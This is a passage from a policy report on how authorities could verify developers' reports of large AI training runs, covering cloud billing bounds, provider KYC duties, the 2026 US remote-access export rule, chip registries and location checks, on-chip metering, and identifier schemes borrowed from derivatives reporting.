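The invented run used 20,000 chips for 62.5 days, so the provider bills for 30 million chip-hours. Without seeing any of the developer's code, it can calculate the most that those machines could have done at their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second:

30 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is an upper bound because no developer achieves 100% utilisation. At the usual 20% to 60%, the same hours give 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the true figure of 4.3 × 10^25. The bill alone therefore shows that the run passed the EU's threshold, provided all the hours went into one model.

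The bound assumes a 16-bit number format and doubles if the developer trained in 8-bit. It also covers only this provider's machines.

A KYC rule would have to state what utilisation providers should assume. Otherwise, two providers could look at the same billing records and disagree about whether to report a run. The hypothetical run would be just above the 10^26-operation threshold used in California and New York at peak speed, but well below it at any normal utilisation.

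The table shows how the provider's record would compare with four possible reports from the developer.

| Developer's report | Provider's record | What the authority would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 20,000 chips, 62.5 days | 30 million chip-hours | The records agree, at 40% utilisation |
| 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4,000 chips, 62.5 days | 30 million chip-hours | The report leaves 24 million chip-hours unexplained |
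| 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 20,000 chips, 62.5 days | 30 million chip-hours | The hours agree, but utilisation would be only 8% |
| None | 30 million chip-hours | The developer may have an undeclared run |

In the example from the discussion of the EU's rules, the developer's two estimates agreed perfectly even though its report of 4,000 chips was false. The authority could detect the false report from the cloud provider's bill if the report and the bill both carried the run's identifier. Some derivatives regulators already require this kind of two-sided reporting, in which both parties to a trade report it separately.

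### Was it training?

A developer with 24 million unexplained chip-hours could say it used them for something else. This might be true, since developers also rent chips to serve users, test small models and generate data.

Data from the cluster could help test that claim. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange results over a fast network at regular intervals. Chips that answer users usually work in smaller groups, and their workload rises and falls with demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives a fairly hopeful assessment of whether providers could tell the two kinds of workload apart.

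Some kinds of training look much less distinctive. In reinforcement learning, which developers now often use after pre-training, the model generates many answers, and the developer uses scores for those answers to adjust the weights. While the model is generating, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. The same is true when a model produces synthetic training data. A developer could also disguise training by breaking up its jobs or mixing in other work, and *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that making classification robust to evasion is still a challenge.

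The paper suggests that "confidential computing" services might eventually let customers prove what data they used, or that they ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything sensitive. For now, an inspector who doubted the developer's explanation would probably learn more by asking the developer for its job logs from the missing hours.

### Foreign customers of American providers

Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that also called for reports from developers, gave American compute providers duties concerning their foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes these duties as running a Customer Identification Program, which is essentially know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and telling the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. The paper recommended extending the scheme to domestic customers that use frontier-scale compute.

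In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put these duties into effect. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. For tracing, the rule was better than Egan and Heim's proposal in one way, because providers would have reported the training itself and not just a customer's risk profile.

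The department does not appear to have finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. The revocation didn't affect a January 2021 order that called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so the department could perhaps still complete that part of the rule.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

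US export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but apparently not from renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, as data centres there began supplying computing power to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, while the bureau was still collecting comments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such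 a customer after buying the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence too. Centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule is mainly a licensing requirement. It also creates some duties to identify customers, keep records and file reports, but none of them requires a provider to report a training run.

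| Type of duty | What the rule requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission to supply chips or computing power for covered customers above the threshold | All other customers |
| Identification | Checks on who owns or controls a data centre's customers | What the customers train |
| Record-keeping | Evidence of those checks, which the chip seller must obtain and be able to provide | Routine delivery of the evidence to the government |
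| Reporting | Monthly reports on some chip shipments, and a filing for the recommender-system exemption | Training runs and their compute |

If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the chip seller knows about a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the problem before it goes ahead. This presumption gives the identification duty much of its force, because a data centre that wants more chips has a strong reason to check its customers, even if it has never dealt with the US government. Sellers must also warn buyers that they will need a licence if they later use the chips for a covered customer, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

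The monthly reports cover shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going there now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, and the seller must report shipments that use this exemption. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The bureau could learn from such a report that 20,000 chips had gone to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, but not who later rented them.

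The other filing concerns data centres whose covered customers use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The exporter needs no licence in these cases but must submit information about the arrangement.

### How the rule would treat the invented run

The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An NVIDIA H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so National Law Review calculates that 758 of them exceed the threshold. The invented cluster, with 20,000 similar chips, has a TPP of about 320 million, or 27 times the threshold.

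This threshold is very low compared with those in the laws for developers. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. But TPP measures speed, while Egan and Heim would count total operations, so a customer just below the TPP threshold could keep training for years without triggering the licence requirement.

If the hypothetical developer were French and rented its chips in Malaysia, the data centre would only have to establish that no covered company owned or controlled the developer. Neither the French nor the American government would automatically hear about the run. If the developer were Chinese, supplying the computing power would require a licence, and the application would presumably identify the customer.

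Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by hiring a French company to do the training. To apply this, a data centre has to know something about its customers' own customers, which a bill doesn't show.

The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. It therefore wouldn't cover a Chinese company that rented 20,000 chips in Texas. The rule proposed in January 2024 would have covered that company as a foreign customer of an American provider.

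The legal basis for the new rule is also uncertain. The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau can regulate remote access without a new law. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, but Congress hasn't passed it. If a court narrowed the rule, data centres would have less reason to check their customers.

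### Splitting the work

A developer could avoid a provider's reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. If the hypothetical developer divided its run equally among five, each would supply about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and none would have to report it if their threshold were 10^25 FLOP.

Egan and Heim foresaw the problem and called for cooperation among providers and with the government, and for guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law. It would be simpler to set the providers' threshold well below the developers', perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, and have the authority add up the reports under each entity code. If a developer used a different shell company for each contract, the authority would have to group the companies by beneficial owner.

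The remote-access rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources and operate as one. This definition should cover many runs that use several sites at once.

A developer could also train at one provider for 12.5 days, then copy the weights to the next and continue there, without linking the data centres. The run would stay below a threshold based on total operations at each provider but exceed one based on speed, because every provider would supply all 20,000 chips in turn. A KYC scheme should probably use both measures.

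### Providers in other countries

About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission could receive notice of a training run but have no practical way to make the compute provider confirm it. The United States has more influence over foreign data centres because its export controls still apply to chips after they are exported.

The EU could instead put the duty on developers. Before placing a large model on the EU market, a developer would have to name its compute providers and submit a signed statement of chip-hours from each. The developer would then be responsible for getting its providers to cooperate. A provider could still sign a false statement, and the requirement would have no effect on a developer that never notified the Commission.

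*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that many countries would have to adopt such oversight, since developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker rules. Foreign governments might also be reluctant to use American providers that report on their customers. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services partly because a ban could lead China to develop its own capacity or find access elsewhere. Once a customer leaves, the provider can no longer report how much compute that customer uses.

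### Privacy and trade secrets

Competitors who saw a developer's bills could infer how large a model it is building and when it might be ready. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks reply that the provider already has this information and that the authority doesn't need the customer's code, data or conversations with users. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes limiting the scheme to customers with workloads costing at least tens of millions of dollars, which would leave ordinary cloud users unaffected.

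That answer works well for billing totals but less well for detailed cluster data, which might reveal something about how a developer trains its models. Sharing reports among providers would be even riskier, because companies such as Google and Amazon rent out compute and also build their own models. The reports should therefore go to the authority, not to other providers.

### Developers that own their data centres

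The largest gap is that some leading developers, such as Meta, run their own data centres, so no outside provider has records to compare with their reports. Other developers have close partnerships with large cloud companies. These companies keep the records, but they may have invested in the developers and have reasons not to cause trouble for them.

Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could monitor their internal use of compute and keep the same records as a cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a company shouldn't escape the rules by classifying its use as internal. Covering internal use would close the legal loophole, but the records would still come from the company under examination. Those records would have some value, since a false report would have to match the data-centre team's logs, and more employees would have to know about the deception.

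Outsiders do hold some evidence about these data centres, including the chip maker's sales records and the electricity supplier's bills. If the invented developer had bought its 20,000 chips, the sales records would support the same upper bound of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for 62.5 days of use. But they wouldn't show whether the chips were used for one training run, several smaller ones or responses to users.

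## Chip serial numbers and location checks

A developer that owns its data centre has no compute provider to confirm its reports, but it still has to get its chips from a supplier. Chips are much easier to number than training runs because each is a single physical object with clear boundaries, and a developer can't merge two of them or turn one into something else. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips and already give each one a serial number.

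Many chips also contain an identifier that is harder to copy than a number on a label. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách riêng* (2026), NVIDIA gives each data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip most developers use for AI) a digital certificate during manufacture. The chip can sign messages with the certificate's matching secret key, so the recipient can check which chip sent them.

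Software can also read a GPU's identifier, and outsiders can sometimes see it. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 NVIDIA B300 chips on monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet. The US tightly restricts exports of these chips to China. The pages showed each chip's model and unique identifier, and the pages' internet addresses appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the traffic might only have passed through China, and how the chips reached those networks is still unclear. With a chip registry, an official could have looked up the 32 identifiers and started by asking the last recorded owners about the chips.

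### What a chip registry would record

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a more drastic proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries with limits on the number of operations a chip can perform. A registry for tracing training runs would need entries at four points in a chip's life.

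| Event | What the entry would record | Who would declare it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip number, model and peak speed | The maker | The factory's production records |
| Sale | New owner's entity code and the chip's location | Seller and buyer | The other party's declaration |
| Rental | Customer's entity code, dates and number of chips | The compute provider | The customer's report of its run |
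| Destruction | Date and method | The owner | A recycler's record or an inspector's visit |

The registry would have to record sales to every middleman. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A smuggler can divert it at any of these sales. If each buyer had to confirm receipt, the registry would at least show where the chip was last delivered.

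As with cloud customers, the registry would need to record who ultimately owns each buyer, not just the buyer's entity code. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that shell companies were the largest of three routes by which restricted chips reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

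The registry would need a minimum size for the rentals it records, because a provider can rent the same chip to several customers in one day. Destruction is the easiest entry to fake. Because chips do fail, an owner could report working ones as scrap and sell them, and they would no longer be tracked.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A registry entry shows where the owner says a chip is. A location check can test that claim by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method, which relies on "landmark" servers in known places. A check with a signed reply would go as follows:

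1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records the time the round trip took.
4. The authority converts this time into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmark servers repeat the test, and the chip must be within the maximum distance of each.

The fourth step works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second:

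maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Only the 1,500 km limit is certain, but the true distance is usually much shorter because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment adds delays.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and they reply to a server there in 10 milliseconds. The chips can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip at the speed of light would take about 17 milliseconds. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chips could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes Beijing. But they might still be in Singapore on a slow connection, so a slow reply only gives the authority a reason to investigate further.

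A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so IAPS considers the method harder to fool than GPS, though it is much less precise. This imprecision matters most near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city in under a millisecond to show that it isn't in China.

The check locates the secret key, which may not be in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A smuggler could then ship the chips out of Singapore and leave a cheap computer there to answer the messages. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

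The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that software checks would still deter large operations, because a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument seems fair for tracing, because the runs that matter also need thousands of chips. It is less convincing if a smuggler can extract keys with a routine procedure, since repeating that procedure would mostly take more labour.

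### What CSET found

In 2026 Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a CSET study of ways to establish where exported chips are. They compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and signal delay. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also weren't accurate or verifiable enough.

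The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Tavenner reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. But BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes how smugglers can fool inspectors by showing them replica servers that don't work while the real chips are elsewhere.

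IAPS estimated that a software system for delay checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a smuggling case in which more than 8,000 chips were worth $300 million. At that price, $1 million would have bought fewer than 30 chips. IAPS's estimate presumably leaves out the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, which could be much higher.

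According to Feldgoise, location checks can give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they wouldn't stop it completely, and nobody can know how much they would deter. He also says that using signal delay to locate chips has serious limitations. One is that the method measures only how far away a chip is, so it cannot show who is using the chip or what it is computing.

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The CSET interview cites an outside estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The research institute Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS have built statistical models from the known cases, but the results depend on how many cases remain undetected. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times as large if 90% is.

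Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled GPUs provide about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it. An NVIDIA spokesperson called smuggling "a nonfactor" and said that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent. This figure covers only diversion that reached the courts, so it's a poor guide to the total.

Even the lower estimates could matter for tracing. If the 450,000 figure is right, smugglers moved enough chips for 22 clusters the size of the one in the invented example. A company training on smuggled chips has a strong reason not to declare the run, and there may be no compute provider with a proper customer file for the company.

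### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

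The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, according to people familiar with the talks, Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

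The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. An earlier draft would have accepted facility inspections, company statements or signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would again be self-declaration, and CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. The measure's effectiveness would therefore depend largely on which mechanisms the department accepted.

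The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives never put anything in writing but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this. Dorsey (2026), who advocates the bill, writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers of delay checks have already demonstrated them on H100s.

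Another objection is that compulsory tracking would look like US government control and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, makes this argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require any way to disable a chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that excludes mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause addresses concerns about sabotage more than concerns about surveillance, because the US government would still learn where other countries keep their chips.

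Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the most important objection for tracing, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This gap is large because renting is common. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented cloud capacity supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before November's remote-access rule.

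### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would itself require chip tracking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began answering questions in Congress the next day. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* quotes the company as saying the aim is to "combat smuggling and diversion". Some neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI) outside the US will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies which chips they have and where the chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery.

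This is better evidence than Foster's recollection that tracking is feasible. It is also a change of policy. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* had described the location feature as an optional update that would use signal delays to servers run by NVIDIA.

Customers install a program on their servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to NVIDIA. The program can't change anything on the chip, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program works with three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but only the newer two support the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so a cluster like the invented one would not get this check.

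NVIDIA hasn't announced when the requirement starts or exactly how it will establish location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed an enforcement procedure or penalty. The 100,000 GPUs covered would fill five clusters of the hypothetical size. That is a useful start, but the figure doesn't show how many diversions the tool would catch.

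A smuggler would not install the program, so Fleet Intelligence can expose smuggling only if somebody compares the chips that are reporting with a list of those that should be, and investigates the missing ones. NVIDIA's sales records could supply part of that list. But NVIDIA would then be selling the chips, holding the records and running the check, so an authority that wanted independent evidence would need its own copy of the records and preferably its own landmark servers.

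### From a chip to a training run

Connecting a chip to a training run would take a record of the work the chip did, because even perfect knowledge of its location wouldn't be enough. Ansari assessed the readiness of 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing AI, five of which monitor the use of compute. A "near-term" rating means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.

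| Mechanism | What it could record | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Deployable | No coverage of privately owned clusters |
| Workload classification | Whether chips were probably training a model | Deployable with a cooperative operator, near-term otherwise | Unknown accuracy against deliberate evasion |
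| KYC checks | Who rented the chips | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site did | Deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing uses similar amounts |
| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip performed | Requires research and development | No working prototypes |

Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But training runs may be rare among the jobs an authority has to examine, in which case many of the flagged jobs would be false positives. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. It would flag about 95 jobs, and only half of them would be training runs.

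A large cluster's power use is hard to hide. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would need up to 14 megawatts before cooling, more than 90 times BLOOM's average. But climate simulations and financial models can also need a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

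On-chip metering would give the most direct evidence of how much computation a run used. In the invented run, each chip performed about 2.2 × 10^21 operations. If each of the 20,000 chips signed a reading at the start and end of the run, the authority could add up the differences between the readings and get 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, without relying on the developer's figures for utilisation or training data. The developer would still have to say which model the operations were used for.

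Ansari compares three designs for such a meter. The cheapest would use counters that H100s already have, but NVIDIA built these for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. The second design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, though none would have a tamper-proof enclosure. The third would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

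Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

Until then, authorities have little to check developers' figures against. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical way to confirm a figure or tell whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. His US example, Executive Order 14110, has been revoked, but California's and New York's laws also rely on developers' figures. The UK doesn't require developers to report such runs, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

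A finished model can sometimes provide evidence about the chips used to train it. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes a November 2026 study of this by researcher Will Depue. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with pseudo-random numbers, and the chip divides this work among its computing blocks, which leaves a pattern that can survive months of training. Hopper chips have 132 of these blocks and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models*.

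Depue reproduced 445 rows of the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly on a Blackwell chip, but not on an H100. His method also identified the correct chip family for all 24 models whose developers had declared their hardware. An authority could use it to catch a developer that named the wrong type of chip. But it works only on models with published weights, and it identifies a family of chips rather than serial numbers, owners or locations. A developer that knew about the method could probably evade it by generating the starting weights on a different chip.

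### Narrowing the search for undeclared runs

A chip registry can show who had enough chips for a training run, but not whether the run took place. By the earlier hardware formula, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, and a run of 10^26 needs about 32,000. An authority looking for an undeclared run could start by asking only the owners and large renters above the relevant number how they had used their chips. It could also check whether their declared work accounts for all their chip-hours.

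These numbers depend on how long the developer is willing to wait. Over a full year, about 800 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP. Faster chips reduce the number further, so the registry should record each chip's peak speed and add up the computing power under each ultimate owner instead of counting chips.

The Chip Security Act wouldn't create such a list, because it covers only chips sent abroad. It wouldn't cover a developer with 100,000 chips in Texas, although American developers run some of the largest clusters in the world. A registry for tracing would have to include domestic chips and chips from other makers, such as China's Huawei, which the US can't compel to take part.

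A chip registry would also have to include chips already in use. Makers could provide their sales records, but these often end with a distributor or server manufacturer. Owners would have to declare the rest, and the authority could compare their declarations with the number of chips the makers had sold.

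## Entity codes, transaction codes and timestamps in derivatives reporting

A chip registry, a provider's bills and a developer's notice can be checked against one another only if they identify the company and the run in the same way. Financial regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 crisis, and the codes they introduced have been in use long enough to show which parts work.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks made many of these contracts privately, or "over the counter", instead of on an exchange. Each bank kept its own records and wrote its customers' names in its own way, and no authority had a full list of the contracts. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had hundreds of subsidiaries when it failed in September 2008, and regulators couldn't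 quickly work out which firms had contracts with which subsidiary or how much each firm might lose.

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report every over-the-counter derivative to a trade repository, which collects the reports for the authorities. About 26 repositories existed or had been announced in 16 jurisdictions, according to CPMI-IOSCO's *Harmonisation of the Unique Transaction Identifier* (2017), guidance from two international committees of central banks and securities regulators. A contract between a French bank and an American fund could appear in two repositories, so the authorities needed common codes to avoid counting it twice.

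### A code for every company

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) has 20 characters. According to *ISO 17442*, an online guide to the format, the first four show which organisation issued the code, and the next 14 identify the company. The last two are check digits, which catch typing errors. ISO's *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* gives the calculation:

1. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35.
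2. Add two zeros at the end.
3. Divide the result by 97 and keep the remainder.
4. Subtract the remainder from 98.

Suppose the first 18 characters of the invented developer's code are 999900DEVELOPER001. (Real codes don't normally spell anything.) The first two steps turn this into

99990013143114212425142700100

Dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 8, and 98 − 8 = 90, so the full code is 999900DEVELOPER00190.

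To test a complete code, a computer converts the letters to numbers, divides by 97 again and checks that the remainder is 1. If a clerk types 007 instead of 001 in the developer's code, the remainder is 19 and the computer rejects it. The BBC's code, 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24, which appears on the programming site docs.rs, passes this test. The developer's code also passes, even though the company is invented. Check digits only show that a code is well formed, so an authority must also look it up in the public LEI database.

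The LEI database gives each company's official name and address, and most companies must also name their direct and ultimate parents. A "parent" is a company that includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts, and a company can decline to name one for certain reasons. The standard excludes private individuals unless they act in a business capacity. If one person owned five shell companies, the companies' LEI records might show no connection between them, so LEIs can't replace records of beneficial owners.

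Companies have to renew their LEIs every year, and many let them lapse. A lapsed code still identifies the same company, but nobody has recently confirmed the company's address or its parent companies. An AI registry could require a current LEI for as long as the developer or its customers use the model.

### A code for every transaction

The Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) consists of the LEI of the organisation that creates it, followed by a value that organisation has never used before. CPMI-IOSCO set a maximum of 52 characters, which leaves up to 32 for the value. Two organisations can use the same value without confusion because their LEIs differ.

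Both parties must use the same UTI, so only one organisation can create it. CPMI-IOSCO's guidance has 13 steps for deciding which one. In simplified form, the job goes to the first of these that applies:

1. a clearing house that is a party to the trade, or a clearing member acting in that role
2. the platform on which the trade took place
3. if more than one country's rules apply, whoever is responsible under the rules with the earliest reporting deadline
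4. an electronic confirmation service, or the party that local rules name
5. the party that the two sides have agreed on
6. the trade repository, if there is only one and it can create codes
7. the party whose LEI comes first when both are spelled backwards

The last rule always produces an answer. Suppose the invented compute provider's LEI is 999900PROVIDER000185. Read backwards, it begins with 5, while the developer's begins with 0, so the developer would create the code. Reading backwards presumably makes the result fairer, because the check digits at the end are close to random. The beginning shows who issued the LEI, so ordinary alphabetical order would always favour customers of the same issuers.

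A trade keeps its UTI if the parties correct a mistake, update its value or end it early. A new UTI is needed if a party changes or if other trades replace the original. For example, when a clearing house becomes the counterparty to each of two banks that traded with each other, the new trades need new UTIs. CPMI-IOSCO preferred to link trades through a separate "prior UTI" field rather than build a trade's history into the code itself.

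The same rules would suit training runs quite well. A run that resumes after a hardware failure would keep its code, while further training by another company would get a new code and a "parent run" field. A merged model could list several parent runs.

### The type of contract and the time

A third code, the Unique Product Identifier (UPI), describes the kind of derivative the parties traded. CPMI-IOSCO's *Harmonisation of the Unique Product Identifier* says the code is meant to let authorities add up similar contracts worldwide. The guidance lists the facts needed for each class of derivative and covers how to identify the underlying asset, according to Finextra's *CPMI IOSCO issues guidance on UPI harmonisation*. A much shorter list of types, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, could be enough for a run registry.

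Derivatives reports also contain several timestamps, including the times of the trade and the report. The standard format puts them all in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as in 2027-01-11T06:00:00Z, where the Z stands for UTC. If each party used local time, a trade between London and Tokyo could appear to have happened on two different days. EU firms must report by the end of the next business day after they make, change or end a contract.

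A firm can enter a false time for a trade, but it can't backdate when the report reaches somebody else's computer. A run registry should therefore itself record when it receives each report.

### Did the reports match?

EU reporting began in February 2014 under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), three years before CPMI-IOSCO published its rules for creating UTIs. The EU chose to have both sides report each trade, and the repositories compare the two reports. Rundle's *Reporting for Duty*, a column from EMIR's first months, reported that as few as 3% of trades could be matched in some types of derivative. The main problem was that each side created its own UTI, so the repositories had two reports of the same trade with different codes and no reliable way to connect them.

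Some people suggested publishing the names of firms whose reports often failed to match. Rundle thought this would not address the cause, which was that regulators had demanded reports before the codes worked. An AI registry that required developers and providers to start reporting before the run code was ready would probably repeat the mistake.

The EU introduced stricter formats in April 2024. Early problems were again widespread, and the trade publication A-Team Insight reported trade-level discrepancies of almost 34%. The EU securities markets regulator ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows how the data changed afterwards.

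| Problem | Share of records, mid-2024 | Share of records, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching report from the other party | About 30% | 10–12% |
| Missing valuation | About 9% | About 10% |
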